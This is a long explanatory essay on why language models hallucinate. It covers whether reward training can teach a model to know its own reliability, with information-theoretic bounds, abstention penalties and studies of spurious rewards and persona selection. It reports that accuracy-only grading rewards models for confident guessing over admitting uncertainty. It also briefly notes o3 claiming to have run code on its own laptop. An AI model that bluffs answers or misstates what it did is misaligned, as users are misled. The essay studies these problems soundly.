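Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the field grades its models as in the c = 0 row. They point out that a model that always guesses when unsure outscores a similar model that signals uncertainty correctly, on any test that gives points only for right answers. They show that "I don't know" is never the best response on such a test, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. For example, a guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, and abstaining has none. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

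Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank an abstention below an answer containing made-up facts. Their claim is mainly about these public tests, which affect models indirectly because developers choose data and methods that raise the scores. The usual RLVR reward also gives no credit for abstaining, so training with it rewards guessing directly. This pass-or-fail grading removes only the pressure to abstain. A model still gains from picking its most likely answer, or from using a search tool when its memory is unreliable.

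*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains far more often and makes many fewer errors, but o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy. Both papers propose stating the penalty for an error in the question. For a model that should answer only when its confidence exceeds t, the penalty is t/(1 − t), which is the threshold formula solved for c. The stated penalty then determines whether the model should guess or abstain, but a model can follow the instruction only if it can judge its own chances of being right.

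The 2025 paper traces made-up answers back to pretraining, earlier than Schulman did. It proves that a model that has learned to match the probabilities in its pretraining text will make errors even if that text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. So fine-tuning examples can't be the only cause. One commenter on Goldberg's essay had pointed out a related problem in a figure from the paper on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Supervised fine-tuning produced fewer made-up facts than pretraining alone, but RLHF produced more than supervised fine-tuning. Another commenter replied that this increase was small and appeared only in the largest model.

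The InstructGPT result is less damaging to Schulman's argument than it looks, because RLHF learns its reward from people's choices between pairs of answers instead of using a score with a known penalty for wrong answers. Schulman said that such comparisons don't effectively show how much better one answer is than another. Suppose raters always prefer a right answer to "I don't know", and "I don't know" to a wrong answer. Scores of 1, 0 and −0.1 fit that order as well as 1, 0 and −9 do, but answering is worthwhile above a 9% chance of being right under the first set and only above 90% under the second. Schulman also noted that raters judge by what sounds right, so a convincing false answer may get a good score. His argument is therefore about what reinforcement learning can do with a well-chosen reward, and InstructGPT did not test that.

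### When a fixed habit earns as much as self-knowledge

Even a well-chosen penalty for wrong answers rewards self-knowledge only if the model's chance of success varies from question to question. Suppose that chance is always 0.55. At c = 1, a model that answers everything earns an average of 0.1 per question. A model that could estimate its own chances perfectly would also answer everything and earn 0.1. At c = 3, both should always abstain and earn nothing. In either case a fixed habit earns as much as self-knowledge, so training doesn't favor self-knowledge.

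Self-knowledge also helps only if the chances of answering correctly fall on both sides of the threshold. If half the questions have a 0.9 chance and half a 0.6 chance, always answering is the best policy at c = 1, because both chances are above 0.5. In the original case, with chances of 0.9 and 0.2, the gain from self-knowledge over the better of always answering and never answering is 0.3 at c = 1, peaks at about 0.39 near c = 1.2, and falls to zero at c = 9.

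The mix of questions matters too. If 90% of the questions have a 0.2 chance, then at c = 1 always answering earns −0.46, never answering earns 0, and answering selectively earns only 0.08. A model that starts out always answering can therefore get most of the possible improvement by refusing everything. Something like this may have happened when kalomaze trained the small model Qwen3-8B on questions about real and invented researchers, as described in the blog post *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*. With an unbalanced mix of the two, the model increasingly denied knowing real people. It learned to tell them apart after kalomaze balanced the mix and changed the reward, which previously had no upper limit. The post doesn't show which change mattered.

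Even when the chances of a correct answer vary in the right way, the model could follow a rule about the question instead of judging itself. If the 0.9 questions are all about capital cities and the 0.2 questions are all about birthdays of obscure people, "answer capitals, refuse birthdays" earns the full 0.4 at c = 1. Goldberg calls such rules, for example never answering questions about people, a weak proxy for abstaining when the answer is unknown. How weak the proxy is depends on how well the rule sorts the questions. Suppose a visible cue, such as how famous the person is, puts a question in the right half 80% of the time. The questions marked as easy have an average chance of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. Answering only those earns 0.26, so self-knowledge can add at most 0.14.

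Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper describes an extreme case, a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never makes anything up, yet it has nothing like an estimate of its own reliability. A rule learned from reward does depend on what the model knows, but it is only behavior fitted to the model's reliability, like the habit of checking long products. Reward favors an internal signal of reliability only if the training questions include many that look alike but that the model answers with very different success rates.

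In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues put SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and stated the scoring in each prompt. The models abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but they were still too confident. With scores rescaled to penalties of 3 and 9, all four averaged below zero, so a program that always said "I don't know" would have outscored them.

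### Building the same information into example answers

Schulman's argument assumes that whoever writes the example answers doesn't know what the model knows. Researchers can find out by sampling the model's answers. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question. If none was right, they replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" before running ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They call this baseline R-Tuning, after an earlier method that also trains models to say "I don't know".

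On four sets of factual questions, without a search tool, R-Tuning cut Qwen2.5-7B's share of wrong answers from 61.4% to 11.3%. Its share of right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 9.8%, so the model was refusing many questions it could have answered. Wei and colleagues score a model by its right answers minus its wrong ones, which is the c = 1 rule. R-Tuning raised Qwen's score from −38.7 to −1.5, but Llama 3.1 8B's only from −20.9 to −13.6. Reinforcement learning with rewards of +1, 0 and −1 did better than R-Tuning on both models, scoring 5.7 with Qwen and 10.5 with Llama.

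The labels in this baseline don't match the scoring rule. If the model has a 0.2 chance of answering a question correctly, it will almost certainly get at least one right answer in 256 attempts, so the question keeps its ordinary label, although the model should abstain on it at c = 1. Researchers could instead label a question "I don't know" whenever fewer than half of the samples are right. With 256 samples, the estimated chance of success has a standard error of at most about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough for almost any threshold. The comparison therefore doesn't test reinforcement learning against the best that imitation can do.

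Wei and colleagues also tried a method that falls between the two kinds of training. The model wrote several lines of reasoning for each question, and they kept one that ended in the right answer or, if the model never got the question right, one that ended in "I don't know". They then trained the model on the kept attempts. This is close to a policy gradient update that gives the kept attempts a weight of one and the others a weight of zero. Goldberg would count it as reinforcement learning, since he uses the term for any method that trains a model using outside scores of its own answers. Much of the disagreement over whether abstention needs reinforcement learning is therefore about terminology. The argument does show that the training signal must contain information about this model's successes and failures, which either kind of training can supply.

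Labels made before training can go out of date here too, because an "I don't know" label becomes wrong once the model learns the answer. Reinforcement learning mostly avoids this problem because it scores fresh attempts at every step. Imitation can do the same if researchers sample again and relabel after each round of training, but the shorter the rounds, the more the procedure resembles reinforcement learning.

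## The case that a pass-or-fail reward carries too little information

Schulman's argument requires the score to carry information about where the model's knowledge ends. The main objection is that a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, even if the model wrote thousands of tokens to earn it. Schulman himself gave one of the best-known versions of this calculation in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), to explain why reinforcement learning works even when only a few of a model's parameters can change. The article doesn't discuss self-models, so whether so little information rules out learning one is a separate question.

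### How much a grade can tell a model

An event is more informative the less likely it seemed. If a model gave something a probability p, learning that it is true carries −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 6.6 bits for p = 0.01. Now suppose the model passes a certain problem with probability p. A pass carries −log₂ p bits and a fail carries −log₂(1 − p) bits. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average information in a grade:

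H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If someone instead shows the model the right answer, it receives −log₂ p bits.

| Pass rate p | Shown the right answer | Told only pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 3.3 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 0.01 | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 0.001 | 10 bits | 0.01 bits |

Pass-or-fail grades on hard problems carry little information because nearly all of them are fails, and a fail rules out very little. If a model considers 100 answers equally likely, learning that one of them is wrong leaves 99, which provides 0.014 bits. Learning that an answer is right provides 6.6 bits, but that happens in only one attempt in a hundred.

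On average, seeing the answer always carries at least as much information as the grade, because anyone who sees the answer can also work out the grade. Above p = 0.5 the formulas seem to give the grade more information. At p = 0.9, for example, they give 0.15 bits for seeing the answer and 0.47 for the grade. But the 0.15 bits apply only when the model's favorite answer turns out to be correct, whereas H(p) also averages in the surprise of a fail.

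The 6.6 bits in the table also apply only when someone else supplies the answer. A model that must find it by sampling needs about 100 attempts per success, so it gets 0.07 bits per attempt from successes and about 0.01 more from failures. So when Wei and colleagues had a model imitate its own successful attempts, each attempt gave it no more information about the right answer than it would have in policy-gradient training, although the imitation penalty applied to every token.

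### A whole training run

A run of 1,000 steps with 1,024 attempts per step delivers 1,024,000 bits, or 128 kilobytes, if every attempt carries a full bit. That is about as much as 20,000 words of plain text. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up 125,000 times as much. Learning by imitation from the same number of texts would deliver far more. Thinking Machines put a language model's loss on typical datasets at around 1 bit per token, so 1,024,000 responses of 1,000 tokens would hold about a billion bits, or 128 megabytes. They add that a model would need this much information to memorize the data, but needs less to learn the general pattern.

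In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information pretraining and reinforcement learning provide per token. Choosing one token out of about 100,000 conveys at most about 16 bits, and Ord estimates that a model late in pretraining still gains about 3 bits from each token. In reinforcement learning, it may have to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning for one bit. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses that each attempt takes a million tokens, so pretraining would provide on the order of a million times more information for the same computation. He also notes that a pass-or-fail grade provides a full bit only when the model passes half the time. Training a model that already passes 99% of the time yields 0.08 bits per attempt, the same as training one that passes 1%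 of the time.

Ord's ratio counts every token of a text as equally worth learning. At 3 bits per token, a worked solution of 10,000 tokens holds 30,000 bits, but most of them concern wording. If the model would have solved the problem 1% of the time unaided, the solution contains closer to the 6.6 bits in the table about how to succeed, which is about 80 times as much as a grade provides. That gap is still large, but it doesn't grow with the length of the text.

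In another respect, the usual count overstates the information that reinforcement learning gets from its rewards. Thinking Machines trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 problems from the MATH dataset, with 32 attempts each, and counts one bit per attempt, or 320,000 bits. They count the same way for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained on 5.3 million attempts. But the 32 attempts at a MATH problem produce at most 32 different answers, and the answer key matches one of them or none. There are therefore at most 33 possible sets of grades, which carry at most log₂ 33, or about 5 bits. In general, K attempts at such a problem carry at most log₂(K + 1) bits instead of K, and fewer when several attempts agree on an answer. The MATH run then provides at most about 50,000 bits, or 6 kilobytes.

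This lower figure holds only if a single final answer counts as correct, the check looks at nothing else, and the model can't see the answer key while writing. The last condition holds in any normal run, but software tests don't meet the first. Sixteen different programs can pass or fail in any combination, so the results of 16 attempts at a coding problem can carry up to 16 bits.

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes a small test of these predictions, in which neural networks had to memorize a number between 1 and N. Networks that saw the number learned it in 2 attempts, regardless of N. Networks told only whether their guess was right needed 19 attempts for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500. This is slightly worse than blind guessing, which takes N attempts on average. The table predicts roughly this result, since a number between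 1 and 100 holds 6.6 bits, and at 0.08 bits per guess, learning it would take about 80 attempts.

A third group got a reward for being close to the number, which carries more information per attempt, and did much worse. These networks took 7,004 attempts for N = 10 and did not finish within 10,000 for the larger values, apparently because they got stuck on answers that earned partial credit. So a more informative reward doesn't guarantee more learning. But the experiment is weak evidence about language models. It used small networks trained from scratch, and when the experimenter tried the task with a language model, only 3 of 120 runs succeeded.

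### From few bits to no self-model

Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens of working for a problem and gets it wrong. It may have made a subtraction error, misread the question, used a formula it half remembered, or skipped a check that would have caught the mistake. Identifying the token where it went wrong would take about 11 bits (log₂ 2,000), but a pass-or-fail grade carries at most one. The simple policy gradient assigns equal blame to all 2,000 tokens. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess by playing games without a coach, where the player finds out who won but not which moves decided it.

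It seems even harder for a model to learn its own limits from a pass-or-fail grade. If it failed because it was too sure of the half-remembered formula, the lesson about itself would be to trust such memories less. But the grade doesn't distinguish that lesson from "that formula is wrong" or "this kind of problem is hard". On this view, the grade can't identify a wrong belief the model holds about itself, since it can't even identify the wrong token.

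This is true of a single attempt, but training averages over many. A token that appears equally often in good and bad attempts gets pushed up and down about equally, while one that leads to failure more often gets pushed down on balance. In the earlier example of 47 × 86, where the model succeeded 90% of the time by splitting and 50% by rounding, a few dozen attempts would be enough for training to favor splitting. The second network in proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes this more efficient. If its prediction of the remaining reward drops from 0.8 to 0.3 after a certain line, that line gets most of the penalty. This extra information comes from earlier attempts, from which the network learned what usually leads to failure.

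A rough calculation also suggests that the reward provides enough bits in total for a useful self-model. Suppose that self-model is a list of the model's success rates on 1,000 kinds of problem, each to the nearest 5 percentage points. Each rate has 21 possible values and takes about 4.4 bits, so the list takes about 4,400 bits. That is less than half a percent of the million-bit run, and it would also fit into the MATH run's 50,000 bits. Estimating a rate with a standard error of at most 5 points takes about 100 attempts, so covering all 1,000 kinds would take 100,000 attempts, a tenth of the million-bit run.

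So the number of bits alone doesn't rule out a self-model of this size. The more serious doubt, raised by the 47 × 86 example, is that most of the bits may go toward learning a simple preference for splitting, and the model might never need the list.

### Few bits, but about the right thing

One reply is that reinforcement learning on language models works far better than the bit count suggests. Developers often see large gains within hundreds or thousands of steps, and sometimes within tens, whereas ten steps of pretraining change little even though every token carries information. The proposed explanation is that most of the information in pretraining is irrelevant to whether an attempt succeeds. A model that imitates a 1,000-token solution learns a great deal about how its author phrases things and much less about whether the solution works, while a grade concerns only whether the attempt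 worked. Ord similarly concedes that the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth little, whereas success at a task is nearly always relevant to that task.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on to each weight matrix. Thinking Machines found that the smallest standard LoRA, with about 3 million trained numbers for Llama 3.1 8B, did as well in reinforcement learning as training all the weights. That was a lenient test, because 3 million numbers can hold far more than 320,000 bits. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, and still brought a Qwen2.5 model of about 8 billion parameters to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

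Their method, TinyLoRA, builds each change to a weight matrix from that matrix's main directions, mixed by fixed random matrices, and trains only the strength of each mixture. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same method to prove limits on how far performance on new problems can fall short of performance in training, since such a small update has little room to memorize answers. Both results make it hard to argue that a few bits can't change a model much. They fit the view that the ability was mostly in the weights already before training, and that training strengthened it.

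For self-models, the reply fits Schulman's point that a score on the model's own answer reflects what that model knows. Pretraining supplies millions of times more bits, but they describe other authors. Even if a grade carries few bits, a model would need those bits to learn its own limits.

The reply also has a limit. Reinforcement learning works well when the model already passes reasonably often and needs only a small change. At a pass rate of one in a million, an attempt carries about 0.00002 bits, and no realistic number of attempts would be enough. Ord suspects that when information is scarce, models improve sharply on the tasks they train on and little elsewhere. If he is right, a model trained on mathematics might learn when its algebra is unreliable but nothing about when its memory for birthdays is. Its self-model would then cover only some of its abilities, which is narrower than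 the loop argument (that acting on one's own outputs rewards predicting oneself) suggests.

### What the weights already hold

The other reply concerns what the bound applies to. Thinking Machines derive it by splitting the update from one attempt into two factors. The first is the direction in which to move the weights to make the attempt more likely. The second is the advantage, a single number equal to the score minus the baseline. The direction depends only on the current weights and the text the model sampled. It therefore reveals nothing about the reward function R to someone who already knows the model and its training history, and everything the update reveals about R has to pass through the advantage:

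I(update; R | history) ≤ H(advantage)

Here, I is the number of bits that one quantity provides about another, and H is the entropy of the advantage. With pass-or-fail grades and a baseline fixed in advance, the advantage can take only two values, so the limit is one bit.

The condition "given the history" includes the current policy. The bound therefore limits what training can learn about the reward, not information about the model itself, which the derivation takes as given. A model's habits, weak spots and changes in confidence all follow from its weights. Perhaps training only needs to connect them to behavior, which could take very few bits. Thinking Machines don't draw this conclusion about self-models, which is an inference from their formula and holds only in part.

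One problem is that the model can't learn anything from the first factor without the second. The direction is a very long list of numbers with a lot of detail about how the model produced its text. But if every attempt at a problem gets the same grade, the advantage is zero and the detail has no effect. The grade determines which way each attempt's update goes. So the model's own text supplies detail that the bound doesn't count, but training can use that detail only to the extent that it correlates with success.

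A more serious problem is that a fact can follow from the weights without being available to the network. Llama's 8 billion weights determine exactly how often it gets 47 × 86 wrong, yet the quickest way to find out may be to run it 100 times. The reply therefore needs the same assumption as Schulman's argument, that the network already has a signal of its own reliability. If it does, connecting that signal takes few bits. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 4,096 activations each, about 131,000 per token. Picking out the one that tracks doubtful answers takes 17 bits, and setting the level at which the model should start checking takes a few more. Real signals are usually spread over many activations, and training doesn't search a list, so 17 is an illustration, not an estimate. Still, even the smallest run above provides far more bits than that.

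If no such signal exists, the network has to build one, and the shortage of bits matters again. The 26 bytes reported by Morris and colleagues come to 208 bits, too few to hold the 4,400-bit list of success rates. If a model trained that way became a better judge of its own reliability, nearly all the knowledge behind the improvement would have to come from the frozen weights. The benchmarks they name are mathematics tests, which don't show whether its judgment improved. The second reply therefore depends on evidence that earlier training leaves a usable signal, and accepting that reply means conceding that reinforcement learning isn't the source of the self-model.

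### Denser signals on the model's own text

The one-bit limit comes from giving a single pass-or-fail grade per attempt. Thinking Machines say the limit may apply only to policy gradient methods, and that a system that also learned to predict its observations could extract more information. Ord notes that a graded score stored as a 32-bit number would raise the limit to 32 bits, though he doubts a model could use more than a few of them. Other methods still train on the model's own samples, which the loop argument requires, but give many grades per attempt instead of one.

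Process rewards grade every step of a solution. Pass-or-fail grades on 20 steps carry up to 20 bits in total and also show where the solution went wrong.

On-policy distillation, in which a stronger teacher model corrects the student's own text, goes down to single tokens. Each token earns

log π_teacher(token | context) − log π_student(token | context)

which is negative when the teacher finds the token less likely than the student did. Thinking Machines illustrate this with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student, a small Qwen model, treated it as arithmetic and forgot that ice melts. The teacher penalized mainly the tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that followed predictably from what came before. The method is also cheaper. In results from the Qwen team that Thinking Machines cite, reinforcement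 learning took a small model from 55.0% to 67.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, in 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation took it to 74.4% in 1,800.

These signals solve the shortage of bits, but distillation also weakens the incentive to self-model. The loop argument relied on a token being penalized for the mistakes it leads to later. Thinking Machines score each token on its own and report that including later rewards didn't help. The teacher's scores also reflect what the teacher would do. On 47 × 86, a teacher that is good at subtraction would score rounding up to 50 highly, even if the student then gets the subtraction wrong half the time. A pass-or-fail grade depends on the student's own abilities, so it would eventually steer the student away from this method, but the teacher's scores might not.

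It is also unclear how much the dense signal helps in general. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues begin *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* by noting that nobody has established when it improves training and when it does harm. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, conclude that a single grade per attempt is most useful for models that can explore and discover better behavior, and that a teacher's token-by-token supervision is better for compressing that behavior into a smaller model.

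Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), described in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), trains a model without a stronger teacher. The model attempts a problem, then rereads its attempt together with feedback, such as an error message from a program that crashed. It assigns new probabilities to each token it already wrote, and training moves the original probabilities toward the new ones. In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote a function to list the numbers up to n, and the feedback was that n should not be included. When the model reread its answer with this feedback, its probabilities dropped only at the few tokens where the mistake was, although it had not seen a correct version.

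On competitive programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy against 41.2% for an improved version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and it matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. Much of that gain could come from the extra information in the error messages. A second experiment is more relevant to self-modeling, because the environment returned only a score. When one attempt at a question succeeded, Hübotter and colleagues gave it to the model as feedback on the failed ones. SDPO averaged 70.2% on science questions and tool use, against 66.6% for GRPO. But after five hours of training, GRPO was still ahead on biology with both models tested, and on tool use with one of them.

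In that second experiment, the environment gave both methods the same kind of grade. The model identified the wrong tokens itself by comparing its failed attempt with its successful one. This is direct evidence against the claim that a pass-or-fail signal can't be used to find the wrong token, and it supports the idea that the weights hold information about the model's mistakes that an ordinary policy gradient leaves unused. Hübotter and colleagues also found that the gains on programming problems grew with the size of the model. But a model that can find its mistake after seeing a correct solution may still have had no sign of trouble while it was writing, when it would need one to decide when to check, search or abstain.

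## The case that the self-model comes from earlier training and reinforcement learning only selects it

If reinforcement learning only connects signals the weights already hold, earlier training must have put them there. Pretraining is the likely source, because it teaches a model to write in the voices of many people and characters, including AI systems. Supporters of this position hold that later training selects one of these characters, the helpful assistant. Most of what looks like a model's knowledge of itself would then be a description of that character.

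### Simulators and personas

A writer who goes by Janus introduced the simulator view in 2022. Alexander (2023), in *Janus' simulators*, explains that on this view a language model is a simulator that takes on whatever character fits the text, rather than an agent with its own goals or an oracle that seeks the truth. The network determines what its characters do next, roughly as the laws of physics determine how objects move, but it does not share the characters' aims. On this view, training with human feedback keeps the simulator but fixes it in one role, so a chatbot's statements about itself are part of that role.

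Marks, Lindsey and Olah, of the AI company Anthropic, give a more specific account in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), which names Janus and Shanahan and colleagues (2023) among its forerunners. They call the characters "personas". In their account, pretraining gives the network a probability distribution over personas, including guesses about what "the Assistant" in a chat transcript is like. Each later training example then acts as evidence, making personas more probable if they would have given that example's response, and less probable otherwise.

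Suppose that after pretraining the network gives a probability of 0.8 that the Assistant is an overconfident expert and 0.2 that it is a careful one. On a hard question, the careful expert admits doubt 60% of the time and the overconfident one 10% of the time. After one example in which the Assistant admits doubt, the probability of the careful expert rises to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08) = 0.6, and after a second it rises to 0.9. The network would then also write as a careful expert on subjects that neither example mentioned. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to equate training with this kind of updating, and they say that later training can teach new skills, such as the syntax for calling a tool.

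Some of the evidence for this view comes from how models describe themselves. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained why humans crave sugar, it wrote of "our ancestors" and "our biology". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Rewarding correct answers doesn't encourage such statements, but they are natural for a network that learned to write from human authors. Training a model on descriptions can also change its behavior. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model replied in German, although its training had included no examples of German replies.

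Other evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features, each active on a recognizable kind of text. Autoencoders trained on a pretrained model usually also work on its finished version, which suggests that later training keeps most of the same concepts. In one comparison that Marks and colleagues cite, under 1% of features were specific to the finished model. But the new features they describe include ones for refusing requests and for answering questions about the model's emotions, which have a good deal to do with the model's own role.

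Later training also affects more than the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one it avoids, and cut the message off before the result. The model continued it with the preferred result 88% of the time and the avoided result 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the pretrained version usually split its probability about evenly. They think the character's traits may carry over into everything the network writes, but they consider other explanations possible.

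### A character's description and a network's limits

The persona account explains a model's statements about itself better than its knowledge of its own reliability. Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author who can't write a character more capable than the author. When a model claims that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, they attribute the mistake to the network, not the character. If they are right, a description of the character doesn't show where the network fails. Documents about AI assistants can't contain the error rate of a network that didn't exist when people wrote them. By the working definition, a description of AI assistants in general is not a self-model, even when it is accurate.

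The position therefore needs another source of information about reliability, which pretraining may also supply. The pretraining loss penalizes misplaced confidence, so a network has to track how uncertain the next token is. This signal isn't tied to any character, and reinforcement learning would only have to link it to the character's behavior, as in Schulman's argument. But uncertainty about the next token is not the same as doubt about an answer. If most writers make the same mistake, a model can be nearly certain of the next word even though the answer is wrong.

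### Evidence that reinforcement learning selects

The main experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or selects among existing ones use mathematics and code, where the question is easier to test than in self-knowledge. They bear on self-models by analogy. If reinforcement learning only selects, it can make a model use its existing self-tracking features more, but it can't build new ones.

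Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 0.02 on it and a pass@128 of about 0.92. The trained models were ahead with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128.

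A wrong solution can reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K grade-school math problems that the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these, 24 with at least one valid solution, and the trained model had also solved 25, 23 with at least one valid solution. Luck therefore doesn't explain the result, but a loss of variety might. If training leads a model to use only one method per problem, it loses its occasional successes with other methods, and pass@128 falls even if the model hasn't forgotten anything.

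Yue and colleagues also picked out correct solutions from 2,048 attempts by the base model at the hardest problems of the AIME 2024 contest. These solutions tended to be long and to include reflection on earlier steps. So even before any reinforcement learning, a model can write as if it were checking itself, though this doesn't show that it checks when its work is actually doubtful.

Akgül and colleagues compared four pairs of models, before and after reinforcement learning, token by token. They had each base model solve problems from MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, always taking its most probable token. The trained model would have chosen a different token at only 1% to 4% of positions, and its choice there was on average about the base model's second most probable. The base model's entropy at these positions was about 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere. Akgül and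 colleagues write that the trained model's choice was always among the base model's top five, although their counts include rare exceptions.

They then let the base model write and swapped in the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed. Accuracy rose exactly to the trained model's level, as it must when both models always take their most probable token, because the swaps then reproduce the trained model's answer word for word. In a more informative test, they swapped tokens wherever the base model's entropy was above a threshold, without checking where the models disagreed. This replaced between 1.2% and 8.3% of tokens. It matched the trained model on one pair of models, came close on another, and recovered part of the gain on the other two. The base model is therefore already uncertain at many of the places where training matters.

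Training can teach something new even if it changes few tokens. A chess novice may nearly always have a grandmaster's move among their five candidates but lack the skill to pick it. Similarly, if training taught our multiplier to write "let me check" only after doubtful products, it would change perhaps one token in a hundred, and that phrase would already have been among the base model's likely candidates. The number of changed tokens would be the same whether training had connected an existing signal of doubt to the phrase or built a new signal.

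### Training with random rewards

Random rewards can't teach a model which of its attempts succeeded, so any improvement they produce must come from something else. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned grades. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct grades.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO place on how far an update can move a token's probability. Without clipping, the updates from random grades average to zero. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise far enough to reach the limit, so clipping never blocks its upward updates, but it does block further downward updates once the probability falls below 0.72. On balance, random grades then favor tokens that were already likely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B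 came to reason in the style of computer code more often.

The result does not hold widely. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 contest. Qwen may also have seen the MATH-500 problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the usual chat formatting lowers the accuracy of Qwen's base models, so their measured starting point was probably too low and part of the gain is recovery from the formatting. *Checking the Checkers* describes the explanation for the gains as unsettled.

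The prompts matter too. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 100 mathematics prompts and with 10,000 varied chat prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with the mathematics prompts, but with the chat prompts it barely improved on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another. Olmo 3, the other model, didn't benefit from either set. With the mathematics prompts, its GSM8K score fell from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge was nearly unaffected. The two sets differed in both size and subject, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the problems with random tokens. The results depended sharply on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a math problem, which suggests that the instruction elicited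 an existing behavior and random updates strengthened it.

So a model might track its own uncertainty better after training without having learned anything from the reward. It might also become less accurate about itself, if it already tended toward overconfidence and training strengthened that tendency. Training with random grades is therefore a useful control. If a model judges its own answers better after training with correct grades but not after training with random ones, the improvement depends on information about its successes.

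### How far a pass-or-fail reward can reach

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove limits on selection in a simplified model. Each prompt has a single correct response of N tokens, each token has k options, and a response scores 1 only if every token is right. If the base model produces the correct response with probability α, the number of grades needed to make the model reliable grows as 1/α. This is manageable for α = 0.02. But a base model that is only guessing has α = 1/k^N, which is one in ten billion for ten tokens with ten options each. They prove that in the worst case, no method that learns from such grades can avoid this growth. Grading every token reduces the number needed to something proportional to N × k, which is 100 in this example.

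This supports the selection view for behavior that the base model never shows, as in Goldberg's example of a model that never says "I don't know." The proof doesn't settle whether training can build new self-tracking features, because it holds all the model's internal features fixed and trains only the last layer. It also covers the worst case, and the base model already often shows much of the behavior a self-model would improve, such as choosing between two common methods.

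### Teaching behavior the base model rarely shows

Clay and colleagues tested whether a more detailed reward can overcome this limit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one AIME 2025 problem, using either a pass-or-fail grade or partial credit from another language model that checked for five steps of a correct solution. They also trained one version of the model to produce the correct answer more often and another to avoid it. The table gives each version's success rate over 128 attempts.

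| Starting model | Before | After pass-or-fail reward | After partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained toward the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unaltered | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained to avoid the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach behavior that the base model almost never produces. They add that the unaltered model combined partial steps into valid solutions it had not been shown. In a simpler test, the small model Qwen3-1.7B had to produce a particular movie quote. It succeeded 0.5% of the time before training, 10% after training with pass-or-fail rewards, and nearly 50% after training with rewards for getting close.

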